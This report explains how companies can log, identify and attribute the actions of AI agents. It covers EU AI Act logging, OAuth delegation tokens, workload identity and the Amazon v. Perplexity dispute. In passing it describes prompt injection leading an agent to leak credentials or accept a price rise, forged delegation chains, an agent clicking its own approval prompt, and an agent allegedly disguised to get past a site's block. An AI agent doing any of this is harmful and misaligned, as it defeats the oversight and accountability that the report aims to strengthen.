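The timing of an entry affects what it can prove. If a system logs a refusal only after the fact, the entry is poor evidence that the system stopped anything. An entry written before an email went out shows that the system had allowed it, but not that the email was delivered. A company therefore needs entries from both before and after an action like sending an email. The timing and writer fields are also only as reliable as the program that fills them in. A faulty harness can put the gateway's name in the writer field, so an auditor should check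 which programs had permission to write to the log.

### What the law and standards require

The European Union's AI Act has the most specific logging duties, but they apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but Hanna's mailbox agent probably would not.

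Article 12 requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the ...". The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. Providers are companies that develop a system, or have it developed, and put it on the market under their own name, and deployers are organisations that use it.

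Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep these automatically generated logs when the logs are under their control. They must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

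A July 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Companies should take such details from the amended Act rather than from logging proposals. Sharif's August revision still gives August 2026 as the start date, and the March version wrongly places the six-month minimum in Article 12.

The Act lists fields for only one kind of use, remote biometric identification, which includes matching faces from a camera against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. For every other high-risk use, the provider has to work out which events and fields are relevant. Zhao argues that Article 12 is not sufficient because a company could have automatic logs and still be unable to show that a person approved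 each email.

Technical standards should eventually fill in some of this detail, but they were unfinished when Zhao checked in late September 2026. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, had been at the final-draft stage since 28 August. The European standards bodies listed prEN 18229-1, which covers logging for trustworthy AI, as "Under Approval".

NIST's recent AI drafts are less useful for agents. Its July 2026 AI documentation templates cover models and datasets but leave entire systems to future work. Zhao notes that they therefore have no defined place for an approval step or an execution policy. Under Singapore's framework for governing agentic AI, organisations should extend identity management to agents so that they can track what each agent does and establish who is accountable.

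Drug and medical device makers have worked under a more concrete rule since 1997. The US Food and Drug Administration's regulation on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails that independently record when operators create, change or delete a record. A change must not obscure the earlier entry. A signed record must show the signer's name, when they signed and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship. If Hanna's company did the same, its log would distinguish "Hanna read this draft" from "Hanna approved this email for sending".

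The regulation was evidently written for human operators, so it offers little help with delegation to an agent. But its retention rule carries over well. Companies must keep the audit trail for at least as long as they must keep the record it describes.

### How long to keep it

Hanna's company could apply the same principle by keeping the log of an email for as long as someone might dispute the agreement it created. The six years in the table is the time limit for most contract claims under English law. The AI Act's six-month minimum would be too short here, because a finance team might notice the 8% price rise only when it closes the annual accounts. By then Exchange, which keeps mailbox logs for 90 days by default, would have deleted the log. Sharif recommends 12 months for high-risk systems, to allow for audits and investigations, and six months for others.

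Records that an auditor has to read together need to be kept for the same length of time. If the gateway keeps its log of sent emails for six years but the authorization server deletes approvals after 90 days, an auditor can no longer check whether an older email was approved, just as if the approval had never been recorded. The company also has to keep old versions of its rules and of the list that connects each agent identifier to a program and owner, because an auditor in 2029 will need to know which agent acted in 2026 and what it was allowed to do.

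### Full logs and privacy

Keeping everything would make investigations easier, but it would also create a detailed record of Hanna's working day and a second copy of her mailbox, including messages from people who never agreed to deal with an agent. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires organisations to limit personal data to what their purpose needs and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how companies design logs, and admit they have not shown which privacy techniques leave a log detailed enough for an audit.

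Some data can be left out of a log with almost no loss to an investigation. The July AIMS text advises against logging full access tokens and suggests recording a token's identifier or hash instead. Anyone who can read full tokens in a log could use them as credentials. The hash still lets an investigator confirm which token an agent used.

Sharif applies the same idea to content. Log entries in this format must not contain raw inputs or outputs. The entry for a tool call contains the tool's name and a hash of the parameters. For an email, the parameters would include the recipient and the text. If the supplier later produces a copy of the email, an auditor who can reconstruct the exact parameters can check whether they match the hash.

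But the recipient is now inside the hash, so nobody can list the emails that left the company from this log alone. The log is again not enough to check the rule about outside recipients. Sharif allows companies to keep the raw data for debugging in a separate system with access controls, linked to the log by record number. If a rule depends on the recipient, though, that system holds evidence, and the company has to protect and retain it like the log.

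Hashing the recipient's address as a separate field would help the auditor but hide little, because anyone with a list of the company's 300 suppliers could hash each address and see which one matches. A keyed hash prevents this for anyone without the secret key needed to compute it. Often a less detailed field is enough. To check the approval rule, the gateway only has to record whether the recipient was outside the company. To check a ban on writing to particular firms, it has to record the domain. Zhao advises that the second writer keep only the fields needed to decide the rule, so the company should write its rules before choosing the fields.

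The company can limit access to the details it has to keep. An investigator looking into the price rise needs the entries for one supplier over a few days, and Hanna's manager does not need the log at all. The company should also log who reads these records, since a person with access could otherwise browse them unnoticed.

Erasure requests are harder to handle because deleting an entry from a hash-chained log breaks the chain. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions that include legal obligations and legal claims. In Sharif's March version, a "tombstone" replaces the erased entry. It keeps the record number, the time, the link to the previous entry and the original entry's hash, which lets a checking program accept the break.

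The tombstone also replaces the original outcome with "success", apparently because the deletion succeeded. If the erased entry recorded an email that a policy check had blocked, a search for blocked actions will no longer find it. The tombstone includes a reason for the deletion, but the format has no field for who ordered it. A company that uses tombstones should record that person's identity and keep the original outcome. Otherwise, an administrator could remove an embarrassing entry and label the deletion a privacy request.

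## Giving each agent an identity separate from people's accounts

A log can have a field for the agent, but the mail server can fill it in correctly only if the agent has signed in as itself. Two common set-ups prevent this. In one, a company creates a service account, meaning an account for software rather than a person, and lets all its agents use it. In the other, an agent works with a person's own credentials. For the email that accepted the price rise, the two set-ups would produce log lines something like these invented ones:

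```
16:12:07  account=svc-agents  action=send  to=supplier.example
16:12:07  account=hanna       action=send  to=supplier.example
```

The first line suggests that software sent the email, but if twelve agents share the account, any of them could have sent it. A reader of the second line can't even tell that software was involved.

An agent that starts with its own identity can also switch to one meant for people. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), permissions belong to roles, which a person or program can take on temporarily. AWS warns against letting an agent switch into a human role, partly because the agent gains permissions it should not have. Log entries made after the switch would show the human role.

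*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an exploratory proposal by an Anthropic engineer, gives a practical reason why companies share credentials among agents. Employees create agents for a particular chat channel or code repository, but usually aren't authorized to issue credentials for the services those agents will use. The company therefore ends up with one credential for the whole installation, and the services can't tell the agents apart.

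It is hard to say how common credential sharing is, because none of the three sources here gives a dependable rate. The Cloud Security Alliance's estimate comes from a vendor-funded survey. IAMDevBox (2026) cites an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools. It found that 53% relied on static API keys (fixed secret strings that a program sends with each request) and 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for granting limited access. A static key is easy to share, but the analysis doesn't show how many agents used each one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) makes a judgement about a broader problem. After reviewing 89 sources, it concludes that few documented deployments reliably trace every consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated,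 and let the person contest it afterwards.

### Deciding what counts as one agent

The first step is to list every agent, the accounts it uses and the person responsible for it. AWS advises companies to look for roles that agents and people share, and to create a separate role for each type of agent. This search would miss Hanna's agent, because she installed it herself and connected it to her own mailbox. To find agents like hers, the company has to check which outside programs its employees have allowed into their accounts.

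It then has to decide what counts as one agent. There are at least four options:

| One identity for each | What the log can tell apart | What it can't tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The mailbox agent and the coding agent | Hanna's copy and her colleague's copy |
| Deployment | Hanna's copy and her colleague's copy | Monday's run and Tuesday's run |
| Session | Monday's run and Tuesday's run | The main agent and a helper it started |
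| Sub-agent | The main agent and each helper | Two steps by the same helper |

Finer-grained identities are better for attribution, but there are many more of them to manage. Suppose a company deploys 200 agents and each runs 50 sessions a day. With one identity per deployment, the company has 200 identities. With one per session, it issues 10,000 a day, or more than 3.6 million a year, and has to keep a record of what each one referred to. If every session also starts three helpers with their own identities, the total quadruples.

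Existing guidance differs on which unit should get its own identity. AWS recommends a role for each type of agent, which is close to the product level, and suggests putting finer detail in the session name that appears in the log. Carleton's agents are closer to deployments, since each may last for weeks or months.

For most companies, one identity per deployment is probably the best starting point, with the session and any sub-agent recorded as extra fields in each log entry. However, the harness usually fills in those fields, so a faulty harness can get them wrong. A separately issued identity is harder to get wrong because another system checks it. It is worth issuing one to a sub-agent that has permissions the main agent lacks, or that reads messages from strangers. Surapani and colleagues note that sub-agents may have hidden prompts, separate memories and their own credentials.

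Even the most specific of these identities may not show why an agent acted as it did. If the vendor replaces the language model behind Hanna's agent on Monday night, the agent can behave differently on Tuesday under the same identifier. The company can log the model version and a hash of the agent's standing instructions, but when the model runs on a vendor's servers, the harness can usually record only which model it requested.

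### From an identifier to a credential

Engineers faced much of this problem before AI agents existed. Large companies run thousands of programs that call one another, and each program has to identify which program is calling it. Engineers call such a program a workload, which Potaroo's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts* defines as a running instance of software executing for a specific purpose.

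SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a widely deployed set of specifications for giving workloads identities. The IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) working group is turning the same model into internet standards. According to the blog API Evangelist, WIMSE also specifies how workloads present their identities to one another, which SPIFFE left to each deployment.

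Kasselman and colleagues treat an AI agent as one more workload. Their framework, AIMS, is a stack in which each layer depends on the ones below it. The bottom layer is the identifier, and above it are credentials, the process for issuing them, authentication, authorization and monitoring.

Each agent gets exactly one WIMSE identifier, which can be a SPIFFE identifier. A SPIFFE identifier combines a path with a trust domain, the area within which one authority issues identities. Hanna's agent might have the path `agent/7f3d9a2e` in her company's trust domain. Carleton would make the identifier permanent and never give it to another agent. If the company reused an identifier, an investigator in 2029 could blame a new agent for something an earlier agent did in 2026. The agent can also have a readable name, such as "Support Triage Agent", but people may change that name, so it is unsuitable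 for deciding permissions or attributing actions.

Any program can write `agent/7f3d9a2e` in a request, so the agent also needs a credential, such as a certificate or signed token, that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. The agent authenticates by proving that it has the matching private key. A static API key doesn't provide this proof, because anyone with a copy can use it. Kasselman and colleagues consider static keys unsuitable for agents for this reason, and because the keys carry no identity, usually last a long time and are hard to replace.

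Before issuing a credential to an agent, a separate program might check which machine the agent is running on, whether its software matches an approved version, and which platform started it. In their February draft, Kasselman and colleagues compared this to checking a person's identity before opening an account. Their July draft lets each company choose what evidence to rely on, from proof produced by special hardware to the operator's word. Two agents with identical-looking credentials may therefore have gone through very different checks. Passing the check is also little evidence of how the agent will behave, since an approved program can still read a malicious email and follow the instructions in it.

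**Keeping credentials short-lived.** Every agent credential must expire, and software renews it automatically. This limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential, and it lets the company retire an agent simply by no longer renewing its credentials. In Carleton's example, the platform hosting the agent signs a statement about it that is valid for five minutes, and the agent exchanges the statement for an access token. If that token lasts an hour, a retired agent could keep working for up to 65 minutes. Carleton points out that no signal yet exists to notify the services an agent uses that it has been permanently retired.

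**Keeping keys away from the model.** Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the language model access to the agent's credentials, because hidden text in a message could trick the model into revealing them. Bu (2026), in *Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth (editor's copy)*, argues for separating the part that uses credentials from the part that plans in natural language, and giving the part that uses credentials narrower permissions. Leaving the key out of the prompt may not be enough, because an agent that can run commands on the machine where the harness stores the key may be able to read the file that contains it.

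A separate process or a security chip can hold the agent's key and sign with it without releasing it. AIMS recommends such hardware where it is available but doesn't require it. A hijacked agent couldn't copy the key and give it to another program. It could still have the chip sign a harmful request, but the log would then record the action under the right agent's identifier.

These steps take work for every new agent. Carleton's proposal would reduce that work by having an administrator configure a service once to trust the platform that hosts the company's agents. The service would then accept each new agent the first time it appeared, without separate registration. But the service would have to rely on the platform to identify which agents exist and which one is calling. The proposal also covers only agents acting on their own behalf, so it wouldn't be enough for Hanna's.

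### How AIMS uses OAuth

A workload identity establishes which agent is calling, and OAuth then handles what it may do. OAuth 2.0 is the standard behind many of the screens that ask a user to let an app into their account. In AIMS, the process for Hanna's agent would go roughly like this:

1. The agent sends Hanna to the company's authorization server, where she signs in and approves access to her mailbox.
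2. The server gives the agent a temporary code.
3. The agent returns the code and authenticates with its own short-lived credential.
4. The server issues an access token, and the agent presents it to the mail server.

Hanna never gives the agent her password. The token identifies the agent as well as Hanna, so the mail server could write a more useful line:

```
16:12:07  account=hanna  agent=agent/7f3d9a2e  session=0412  action=send  to=supplier.example
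```

This works only if the mail server logs the agent's identifier. A server could check the token correctly but record only `account=hanna`, in which case an investigator still couldn't tell whether Hanna or the agent acted.

Older systems may accept only their own kind of credential. AIMS lets the agent exchange its main credential for one that such a system accepts, but the system's log may then contain only the second credential. The company needs a record of the exchange to connect the two credentials.

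Kasselman and colleagues' framework is still a draft, now with the WIMSE group, and the standards it builds on are also unfinished. IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* listed seven documents from the group in June 2026, all drafts. That list predates the adoption of AIMS.

Lombardo, a co-author of AIMS who works at AWS, is more optimistic. He argues in *Assembly Required* that the industry already has most of the parts and mainly needs to put them together. He reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake now let customers' programs authenticate with workload identities instead of static API keys. This is useful evidence that the approach works in practice, but it shows only that customers can use separate identities on those platforms, not how many do.

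### Agents in a person's browser

A company can make its own mail server recognise its agents, but it can't make outside websites do the same. Suppose Hanna asks an agent in her browser to order printer paper from a shop where she is already logged in. When she logged in, the shop gave her browser a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser sends back with each request to keep her logged in. When the agent clicks a button in that browser, the browser sends the same cookie from the same internet address. The shop's log therefore records every click under Hanna's account, whether she or the agent made it.

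If the shop allows it, the company can open a separate account for the agent and run the agent in a separate browser profile. Otherwise the agent needs some way to identify itself within Hanna's session. Web requests normally include a "User-Agent" line that describes the browser, but the program sending the request writes that line and can put anything in it.

HTTP Message Signatures, a standard for signing web requests, offers stronger evidence. The sender signs chosen parts of the request, such as the action, the address and a hash of the content, so the website can detect changes to them. Kasselman and colleagues point out that signing the "request target" usually protects the path and search terms but not the name of the website. A signature that leaves out the website's name doesn't by itself show which site the sender meant the request for.

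Web Bot Auth, from another IETF group, applies these signatures to bots and agents that visit public websites. Broadly, the company that operates an agent publishes its public keys on its own domain, and each request includes their location. The website can check that the request came from something holding the operator's private key. The signature doesn't show which customer the agent was working for, or whether that customer approved the purchase.

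Signing requests is harder for an agent that runs on a customer's own computer. If the operator puts the same private key in every copy of its browser, someone will probably extract it and use it to sign other requests. The operator could sign requests on its own servers instead, but it would then have to see details of what each customer was doing. It could also give each installation its own key, but websites could then recognise that installation on every visit.

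A valid signature is good evidence that an agent's operator was involved, but a missing signature is weak evidence that a person acted, because an agent can act without signing. Websites could rely on missing signatures to identify people only if nearly all agents signed, and some operators have reasons not to.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

On 4 November 2025, Amazon filed a lawsuit against Perplexity, the company behind an AI browser called Comet, that partly concerns whether an agent has to identify itself. Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025).

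Amazon says it requires all AI agents to act transparently in its store. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon's complaint alleges that it put up a technical barrier against Perplexity's Comet on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update to get around it within 24 hours. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports that Amazon also alleges Perplexity disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. According to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), Amazon argued that trespassing with code is no less unlawful than trespassing with a lockpick, and said the agent made shopping worse for its customers.

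Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying and a danger to user choice. According to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026), it argued in its appeal brief that Amazon's reading of the law would let platforms use criminal statutes to block competing technology that their users had chosen to install.

On 9 March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop Comet from making purchases on Amazon while the case continued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). About a week later, two judges on the Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026).

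On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the order, holding that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or a similar California law. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the court's central point that, when a customer gives Comet a task, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers". Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls the decision the first federal appeals ruling on how the Act applies to AI agents.

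The court knew that the customer was not doing all the work. Its opinion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), describes how Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate Amazon's site. The ruling settles, for now, who "accesses" a computer under two hacking laws, but it doesn't establish that the customer chose each click. If a customer asks for one pack of paper and the agent orders ten, Amazon's log will record the order under the customer's account, and neither side will be able to tell from that entry what went wrong.

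This is a good reason for agents to identify themselves, even if Perplexity is right that customers should be free to use them. Perplexity's worry also seems reasonable, because a shop that can recognise agents can more easily block the ones that compete with its own services. But a rule could require agents to identify themselves without letting shops block them. The lawsuit mixes the two questions because Amazon wants both disclosure and the right to block agents.

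On 10 September the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's renewed request to stop Perplexity, leaving the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, Constantin reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The use of contract law matters because a shop's terms of use could require disclosure even where hacking laws do not.

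Amazon had also just started blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Among other complaints, Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. When Meta launched Muse, it said the assistant can't see people's passwords. Amazon evidently found some way to recognise Muse without a signature, but a shop that has to guess which visitors are agents will sometimes miss one or block a person by mistake.

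## Recording on whose authority an agent acted

An agent with its own identity may still work for several people. Suppose Hanna shares her mailbox agent with two colleagues, and the agent accepts a price rise. A log entry that names only the agent doesn't show whose permission it was using. If it was acting for Hanna, its credential has to name both her and the agent, and the mail server has to log both names.

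### Two tokens for the same email

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, specify how a program can swap one token for another at an authorization server. Their standard, also called RFC 8693, covers both impersonation and delegation. It has special fields for JSON Web Tokens, a common format in which a token is a signed list of named fields called claims. With a few routine claims left out, an impersonation token for the 16:12 email could look like this:

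```
{
  "aud": "https://mail.example",
  "sub": "hanna",
  "scope": "send"
}
```

The claim `aud` is the service that should accept the token, `sub` is the subject, whose rights the token conveys, and `scope` is what the token permits. A delegation token for the same email has one more claim, `act`, which names the actor:

```
{
  "aud": "https://mail.example",
  "sub": "hanna",
  "scope": "send",
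  "act": { "sub": "agent/7f3d9a2e" }
}
```

The mail server would accept either token and send the same email. Its log would differ, provided that it records the actor at all:

```
16:12:07  subject=hanna                          action=send
16:12:07  subject=hanna  actor=agent/7f3d9a2e    action=send
```

Jones and colleagues write that a program impersonating someone is "indistinguishable" from that person within the rights the token gives it. The authorization server may have a record that it issued the impersonation token to an agent, so an investigator might find the agent's name there. But this second log must have been kept long enough, and the investigator needs a way to match its entry to the email.

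The token the agent gets depends partly on its request. The request always includes a subject token, which represents Hanna, and can include an actor token, which represents the agent. Delegation is impossible without an actor token, but even when the agent sends one, the authorization server's policy determines whether the new token names both Hanna and the agent. A company that wants delegation should therefore configure the server to require it. Hanna's own token can also include a `may_act` claim naming a program that may act for her, which the server can use to reject requests from other programs.

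The AIMS framework uses ordinary OAuth access tokens and requires them to name the agent in a claim called `client_id` and the user in `sub`. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, therefore goes too far in arguing that OAuth without modification forces agents into either impersonation or overly broad static keys. But the AIMS approach creates a smaller problem, because the agent's name can now be in either `client_id` or `act`. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, observes that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent actors across different kinds of token. A service that logs `act` but ignores `client_id` would record an AIMS agent's email under Hanna's name alone.

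### When an agent hands work to another agent

Suppose Hanna's agent passes the supplier's message to a sub-agent that specialises in purchasing, and the sub-agent sends the reply. The sub-agent exchanges the token it received for a new one, and the authorization server nests one `act` claim inside another:

```
{
  "aud": "https://mail.example",
  "sub": "hanna",
  "scope": "send",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent/b81c04de",
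    "act": { "sub": "agent/7f3d9a2e" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` names the current actor, the purchasing sub-agent. The inner one names the mailbox agent that delegated the work to it. In a longer chain, the earliest actor is the most deeply nested.

When the mail server decides whether to send the email, RFC 8693 requires it to consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the server can refuse the email because the purchasing sub-agent is the current actor, but not because the mailbox agent was involved earlier. If the company doesn't want the mailbox agent to start purchases, it has to block them before the handover, while the mailbox agent is still the current actor. The mail server should still log the whole chain, because the earlier names are useful to an investigator.

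The easiest way to lose a link is to skip the exchange. If the harness lets the sub-agent use the mailbox agent's token, the log will show the mailbox agent but not the sub-agent. If the sub-agent makes the exchange but leaves out its actor token, it may get a token that names only Hanna. Even when every agent makes a proper request, the chain stays complete only if the authorization server copies the earlier names into each new token. According to an IETF draft on actor chains, RFC 8693 doesn't define how to preserve and validate a delegation path over successive exchanges.

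A chain can also be false. Suppose a hijacked program has Hanna's token from one job and the actor token of a colleague's agent from another, and submits them together. If the authorization server only checks each token on its own, it will find both valid and issue a new token that records the colleague's agent as acting for Hanna, although she never agreed to that. The server's signature on the new token is genuine, so every later check will succeed. A `may_act` claim in Hanna's token could prevent this, but the claim is optional.

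A later version of the IETF draft proposes that each actor sign its own step, so that a program would need another agent's key to fake a step by that agent. Only three of the draft's six variants include these signatures. Some variants hide part of the chain from the services that receive it, which protects privacy but leaves those services with less to log.

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), the draft under which every participant keeps its own records, also proposes a separate record for each handover. It would contain who delegated, to whom, with what scope and under what constraints, and no actor could remove or reorder earlier records. All of this is still a proposal. *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain of agents trace the chain back to a person and verify the result.

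### One transaction, many programs

After the mail gateway accepts the email, other programs may scan the attachment, file a copy and deliver the message. If the gateway gave each of them Hanna's access token, a compromised scanner could use it to send emails of its own.

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a narrower token for this stage. The gateway sends the access token and the request details to a special token service, which issues a signed transaction token. The gateway passes this token on, and each program must forward it unchanged. The token contains the subject, the purpose, a unique transaction identifier, the program that requested it, and any request details that must not change. In one of the draft's examples, those details are an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares, and the token is valid for six minutes. For Hanna's email, they could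 be the recipient and a hash of the attachment, so the delivery program would detect if the scanner had changed either.

If every program logs the transaction identifier, that identifier can serve as the correlation identifier for all entries about one email. As with access tokens, the programs may log a hash of the transaction token but not the complete token.

But the draft doesn't define a claim for the agent. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes adding one, `act`. Another weak point is the exchange of a transaction token for a replacement, which a program can request. The token service may narrow the permissions but not widen them, and it must keep the subject and the transaction identifier. It must also preserve the list of programs that requested the earlier tokens, but the draft doesn't specify how.

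### Across two companies

A transaction token is valid only inside one trust domain, which in this case is Hanna's company. Suppose the supplier has an ordering system of its own and wants customers' agents to accept prices there. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, describe how Hanna's name could travel with the request:

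1. The agent asks the authorization server at Hanna's company to exchange its token for a short-lived, signed grant addressed to the supplier's authorization server.
2. The agent presents the grant to the supplier's server.
3. The supplier's server checks the signature with the public key of the server at Hanna's company, identifies Hanna, and issues its own access token.
4. The agent uses that token in the ordering system.

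This draft is closer to adoption than the others. According to *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026), the IETF's steering group has approved it, and it is on track to become a Proposed Standard.

The supplier's log could now show that an agent accepted the price on Hanna's behalf. But either authorization server may add, change or remove claims during the exchange. This is useful if, for instance, Hanna has a different username at the supplier. In the draft's example, a bank removes details about a customer's account that a payment company doesn't need. But if Hanna's company removes the agent's name as an internal detail, the supplier's log will show only Hanna's name, as if the agent had impersonated her. An investigator who wants the full chain would need both authorization servers' records of the exchange.

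### Authenticated delegation and what happens afterwards

In all of these schemes, an authorization server issues the statement that Hanna delegated something. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes that she sign the statement herself. The aim is to let any service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, identify the person the agent acts for, and confirm that this person gave the agent the permissions it is using.

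The scheme uses three tokens. Hanna's login provider issues an ordinary ID token when she signs in. An agent-ID token describes the agent and can include its capabilities and known limitations. Hanna then signs a delegation token that refers to the other two, for example by their hashes, and sets out the limits of the agent's authority and the conditions under which the token is valid. A service checks that all three are consistent with one another before it grants access.

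South and colleagues think that plain-language instructions limiting an agent are too ambiguous to enforce alone, so they propose that a language model translate them into formal rules for the user to review. For example, a user writes that the agent may work in the folders about "projectAlpha" but not in financial folders. The model turns this into a list of permitted and forbidden folders, which the user corrects if necessary. The rules apply mainly to resources such as files and databases, because programs can enforce a list of folders far more reliably than an instruction like "draft a financial report". South and colleagues concede that the model may mistranslate, that users may miss the mistake, and that rules go out of date as new folders appear. They leave testing the translations to future work.

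The signature is meant to ensure that the user "knowingly granted" the listed privileges, but as Schneier's objection implies, it proves only that her key was used, not that she read the rules.

A larger gap is that the delegation token doesn't record what the agent does. It can show that Hanna let the agent email suppliers until Friday, but not that the agent emailed a particular supplier on Tuesday, or what it wrote. The token can optionally include an address where services can send records of the agent's actions. Some of the token's limits also work only if the outside service enforces them.

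Surapani and colleagues argue that permission should be decided at each tool call rather than once at the start. They would base each decision on who passed authority to whom and on where the content that prompted the call came from. A delegation token records only the first of these. If hidden text in the supplier's message tells the agent to accept the price rise, the agent still has a valid token from Hanna, so the supplier is in effect using her authority.

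The two main unsolved problems they name are enforcing the rules while the agent runs and limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions. For example, an agent permitted to place orders of up to £500 could place 60 of them in an afternoon, and each order would pass its own check.

The token also does not settle whether the email binds the company. South and colleagues discuss the legal doctrine of apparent authority, under which a principal can be responsible for an act that a reasonable outsider would think was authorized, even if the principal never authorized it. They also describe a case that Air Canada lost after denying liability for what its chatbot had told a customer. A supplier that could check the limits of the agent's authority would have less reason to rely on appearances, which could help Hanna's company if the price rise was outside those limits. But how courts will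 apply the doctrine to AI agents remains uncertain.

### A click and a grant

Many agents ask their user to confirm before they do something risky, and the harness records the answer in a line such as "16:11, user approved". Asking first helps protect Hanna, but the log entry is weak evidence against her because the harness itself displayed the prompt, detected the click and wrote the entry. If a fault made it display "Save draft?" and then send the email, the log would look the same. An agent that can operate her screen may also be able to click the button itself.

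The mail server also can't see any of this. Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, note that confirmations inside an agent's own software don't necessarily produce evidence that the service receiving the request can check. In their draft, the service itself demands approval. For Hanna's email, it would work like this:

1. The agent asks the mail server to send the email.
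2. The mail server refuses, and returns a signed challenge that describes the exact email and explains why it needs approval.
3. The agent passes the challenge to a client, such as an app on Hanna's phone, which presents it to the authorization server.
4. The authorization server checks the signature, works out who has to approve, and asks that person.
5. If the person agrees, the server issues an access token that contains the details of the approved email.
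6. The agent tries again with the new token, and the mail server sends the email only if it matches those details.

The draft's worked example is a payment of £5,000 to a named company, with the agent identified in an `act` claim and a challenge that expires after five minutes. The same structure could describe an email:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "email",
  "actions": ["send"],
  "recipient": "sales@supplier.example",
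  "text_hash": "9b1f47...",
  "attachment_hash": "c07ae2..."
}]
```

If the agent changes the recipient or swaps the attachment after Hanna's approval, the details no longer match those she approved, and the mail server rejects the request. The agent can't reword the challenge either, because that would invalidate the mail server's signature. Someone other than Hanna can also give approval. For example, the authorization server might ask her manager to approve a price rise, and its record would then name the manager.

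Hanna can't judge an attachment from its hash, so the authorization server has to get the file, check that it matches the hash, and show it to her. It should also request her approval somewhere the agent can't click. Even then, the grant proves only that someone using Hanna's credentials approved this email. That is still much better evidence than the line in the harness log, because the program trying to send the email no longer writes the record of her consent.

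The draft is from June 2026 and is at an early stage. The mail server may send a challenge only if the agent has indicated that it can handle one, or if the server has other information that it can. For any other agent, the company has to choose between blocking the email and sending it without this kind of approval. Blocking is safer for an email that commits the company to a price.

### Approving every action or a batch

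Approving each email separately gives the clearest record, since every email has its own grant. But a person who has to approve dozens a day may stop reading them. South and colleagues call this "prompt fatigue" and warn that users may grant permission without a proper review. They don't measure it, but cite work on alert fatigue in security operations centres, where analysts deal with floods of automated warnings. The same thing plausibly happens with approvals, but the cited work doesn't show how quickly people stop reading requests or how many bad ones they let through.

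Whether a person should approve every action or only the risky ones depends heavily on how many mistakes they catch in each case. Suppose Hanna's agent sends 40 emails a day, six of them to suppliers, and costly mistakes occur only in those six. If she reviews only the six, she might catch 80% of the mistakes. If she has to approve all 40 and catches only 20% because she has stopped reading, the company is less safe and its log is full of approvals that mean very little. But if her attention hardly drops, approving all 40 only takes more of her time, and she could also catch an embarrassing email to a colleague. These percentages are invented. A company could estimate its own by occasionally inserting a harmless but obviously wrong request and seeing whether anyone rejects it.

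Hanna could instead approve a limited batch in advance, such as up to 20 emails to three named suppliers, without attachments, before 17:00. The record would then show that she approved a class of emails that included the one at 16:12, but not that she had seen it. It would be weaker evidence of what she intended, but arguably less misleading than a record of 20 approvals she clicked without thinking.

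A batch needs limits that a program can check. The mail server can check the recipient, the time and whether there is an attachment. It can't reliably check "nothing that changes a price", because this depends on what the text means. If the agent can present the same token repeatedly, the token alone can't show how many emails have been sent, so the mail server or a gateway has to count them.

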